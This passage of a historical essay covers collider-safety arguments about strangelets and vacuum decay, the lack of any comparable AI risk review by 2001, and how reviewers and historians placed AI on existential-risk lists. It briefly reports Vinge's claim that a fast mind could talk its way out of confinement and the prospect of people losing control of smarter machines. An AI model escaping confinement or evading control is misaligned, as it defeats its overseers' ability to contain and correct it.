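Leslie had discussed the cosmic-ray argument four years before the review came out. He thought its supporters might have forgotten that cosmic rays would make quark matter only in minuscule lumps high in the atmosphere, and that these might all decay before they touched enough ordinary matter to grow. In that case the Earth's survival would be little evidence that an accelerator was safe.

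The example of the Moon resolves half of this, because the Moon has almost no atmosphere and cosmic rays strike solid rock. The size of the lumps is a separate question. If they are small and decay quickly wherever they form, the collider's lumps should decay too, so Leslie needed a reason to think that an accelerator would make larger or longer-lived ones. One available reason was that the collider used gold nuclei, which are rare both in cosmic rays and on the Moon, and physicists had to assume that lighter nuclei such as iron were a fair guide.

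Another possible objection to the Moon argument is that the two kinds of collision can leave strangelets moving at different speeds. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet it makes keeps moving through the rock and might break apart before it slows down. Two beams that meet head-on can leave a strangelet almost at rest. The Moon's survival therefore supports the collider's safety only with some assumptions about how strangelets behave. The review called these assumptions minimal, but a reader could reasonably have questioned how certain they were.

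*The world is safe from strangelets* reports on a paper that Jes Madsen of the University of Aarhus published in November 2000. According to Madsen, light strangelets are highly unstable, heavy ones are difficult to make in a particle collision, and those in between must be positively charged and would repel nuclei. His calculation gave firmer support to the expectation, which Leslie had mentioned in 1996, that quark matter would repel ordinary matter.

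Leslie and the physicists disagreed less about the vacuum than it appears. He accepted that even head-on collisions between cosmic rays had not reached the energies needed for a disaster. He worried about a future machine that could reach them, which some physicists thought would be possible within two centuries. The cosmic-ray argument does not apply to a machine that produces collisions more energetic than those between cosmic rays.

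### Whether anyone had reviewed AI

Apparently nobody had commissioned a comparable study of AI by 2001. Bostrom's reading list in *Extinction, Human*, from shortly afterwards, gives some idea of what a well-informed author could recommend. It included the collider review for physics disasters, a 1994 paper on the asteroid impact hazard, and three works on nanotechnology, one of them a study by Robert Freitas of the limits on how self-copying machines could consume the living world. No work on the list was mainly about AI.

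A panel could have started to review the risk from AI before the machines existed. Freitas was able to set limits on self-copying nanomachines before anyone had built one, because anything that copies itself needs energy and raw materials. For AI, neurologists could have checked whether the retina was a fair sample of the brain, as Moravec's estimate required, and computer scientists could have examined Vinge's claim that a fast enough mind would talk its way out of confinement.

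Such a panel would have had no evidence comparable to the Moon, however, because nature has produced high-energy collisions for billions of years but never a computer more intelligent than humans. Moravec's marsupials, which died out after competitors arrived from the north, are about the closest thing to a natural experiment. Their extinction shows that more capable rivals can eliminate a species, but not how likely people are to build such rivals or lose control of them.

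The collider was also more likely to attract a review because it was a single machine with known energies and a starting date, and its director's neighbours were worried. Powell and Martindale mention a precedent in physics, a once-secret report explaining why the first atomic bomb would almost certainly not set fire to the atmosphere. AI research was spread over many laboratories, and no single experiment was expected to produce the dangerous machine. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence did not convene a panel on the long-term future of its field until 2008.

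Because of this difference, the word counts should not be read as a ranking of the risks. Physics disasters got the most space in Leslie's article, and within five years they were the danger with the best evidence against it. There was more evidence about them than about AI, but that did not make them a greater risk. A review of AI might also have been reassuring, or it might have found that Vinge was right.

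### What Leslie's reviewers noticed

No reviewer of *The End of the World* is known to have discussed intelligent machines replacing humans. Bracewell and Mark Greenberg, who wrote for the London Review of Books, mentioned computers only in passing, and Smith's exchange with Leslie was about computer failures.

Tännsjö doubted the doomsday argument and also thought Leslie had neglected the repugnant conclusion, which is that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are very good. This follows if total happiness is what matters, and it is awkward for anyone who, like Leslie, wants a long future with a great many people. It would be equally awkward for someone who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy computers, but neither of Tännsjö's objections depends on machines.

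General readers heard more about physics disasters than about AI. In *Quill and Quire*, John Allemang listed nuclear war, overpopulation, comets, exploding black holes and a disturbed vacuum. He complained that some of this was very hard to follow and called burning rainforests "so much easier to comprehend". Reilly, whose favourite risk was the false vacuum, reported in *The Long View* that some people were alarmed enough to picket Fermilab, the accelerator laboratory in Illinois.

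The reviewers' silence about machines may not mean much, because a reviewer with a few hundred words cannot cover 23 entries, and none of them discussed chemical warfare or interstellar clouds either. But they were not avoiding far-fetched dangers, since both Allemang and Reilly picked out the vacuum disaster. If Leslie divided his space in the book as he did in the article, the reviewers had read twice as much about physics as about computers, and the physics material explained how everyone would die.

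### How historians place the lists

Historians agree that AI was on the lists by 2001, but they give different accounts of when it became important. Beard and Torres divide the study of existential risk into three waves. The first grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. The second came with the effective altruism movement after 2009. The third, more recent wave is about global systems.

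Beard and Torres place AI in the first wave. Transhumanists hoped that new technologies would bring about a marvellous future, but as they thought about the benefits in the late 1990s, they gradually came to see the dangers. Beard and Torres quote Bostrom's description of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device, and note that he was echoing Yudkowsky's ideas.

This account explains Bostrom's interest in machines well, but it fits the earlier lists badly, because neither Leslie nor Joy shared the transhumanists' hopes. Beard and Torres name Leslie and Rees as the most notable of the field's other founders, yet they write that work before Bostrom tended to concentrate on specific threats. That is true of Sagan and Carson, but hardly of Leslie or of Asimov, whom they discuss among writers of speculative fiction.

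In *Human Extinction* (2023), Émile Torres, one of the two authors, divides the history of the subject into "existential moods", or widespread attitudes to humanity's future. Torres dates the latest mood to around the turn of the century, when the prospect of new technologies persuaded people that the worst was still to come. On this account, Leslie, Joy and Bostrom took part in the same change, and no single paper marks its beginning.

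Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) begins much earlier and is mostly about how thinkers from the Enlightenment onwards came to see extinction as a real possibility, separate from religious ideas of the end of the world. The lists of the 1990s come late in this history, and Butler's 1863 essay matters as much to the story of machines as anything in *Discover*.

These accounts disagree partly because they are histories of different things. Beard and Torres describe an academic field, which needs an accepted definition and people who work on it full time, and neither existed in 1996. Torres's moods depend on what many people feared, while Moynihan writes about what anyone was able to think. The date also depends on when the historian's account ends. Beard and Torres published their chapter in its present form in 2024, but it covers events only up to 2020, two years before ChatGPT made AI a subject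 of everyday conversation.
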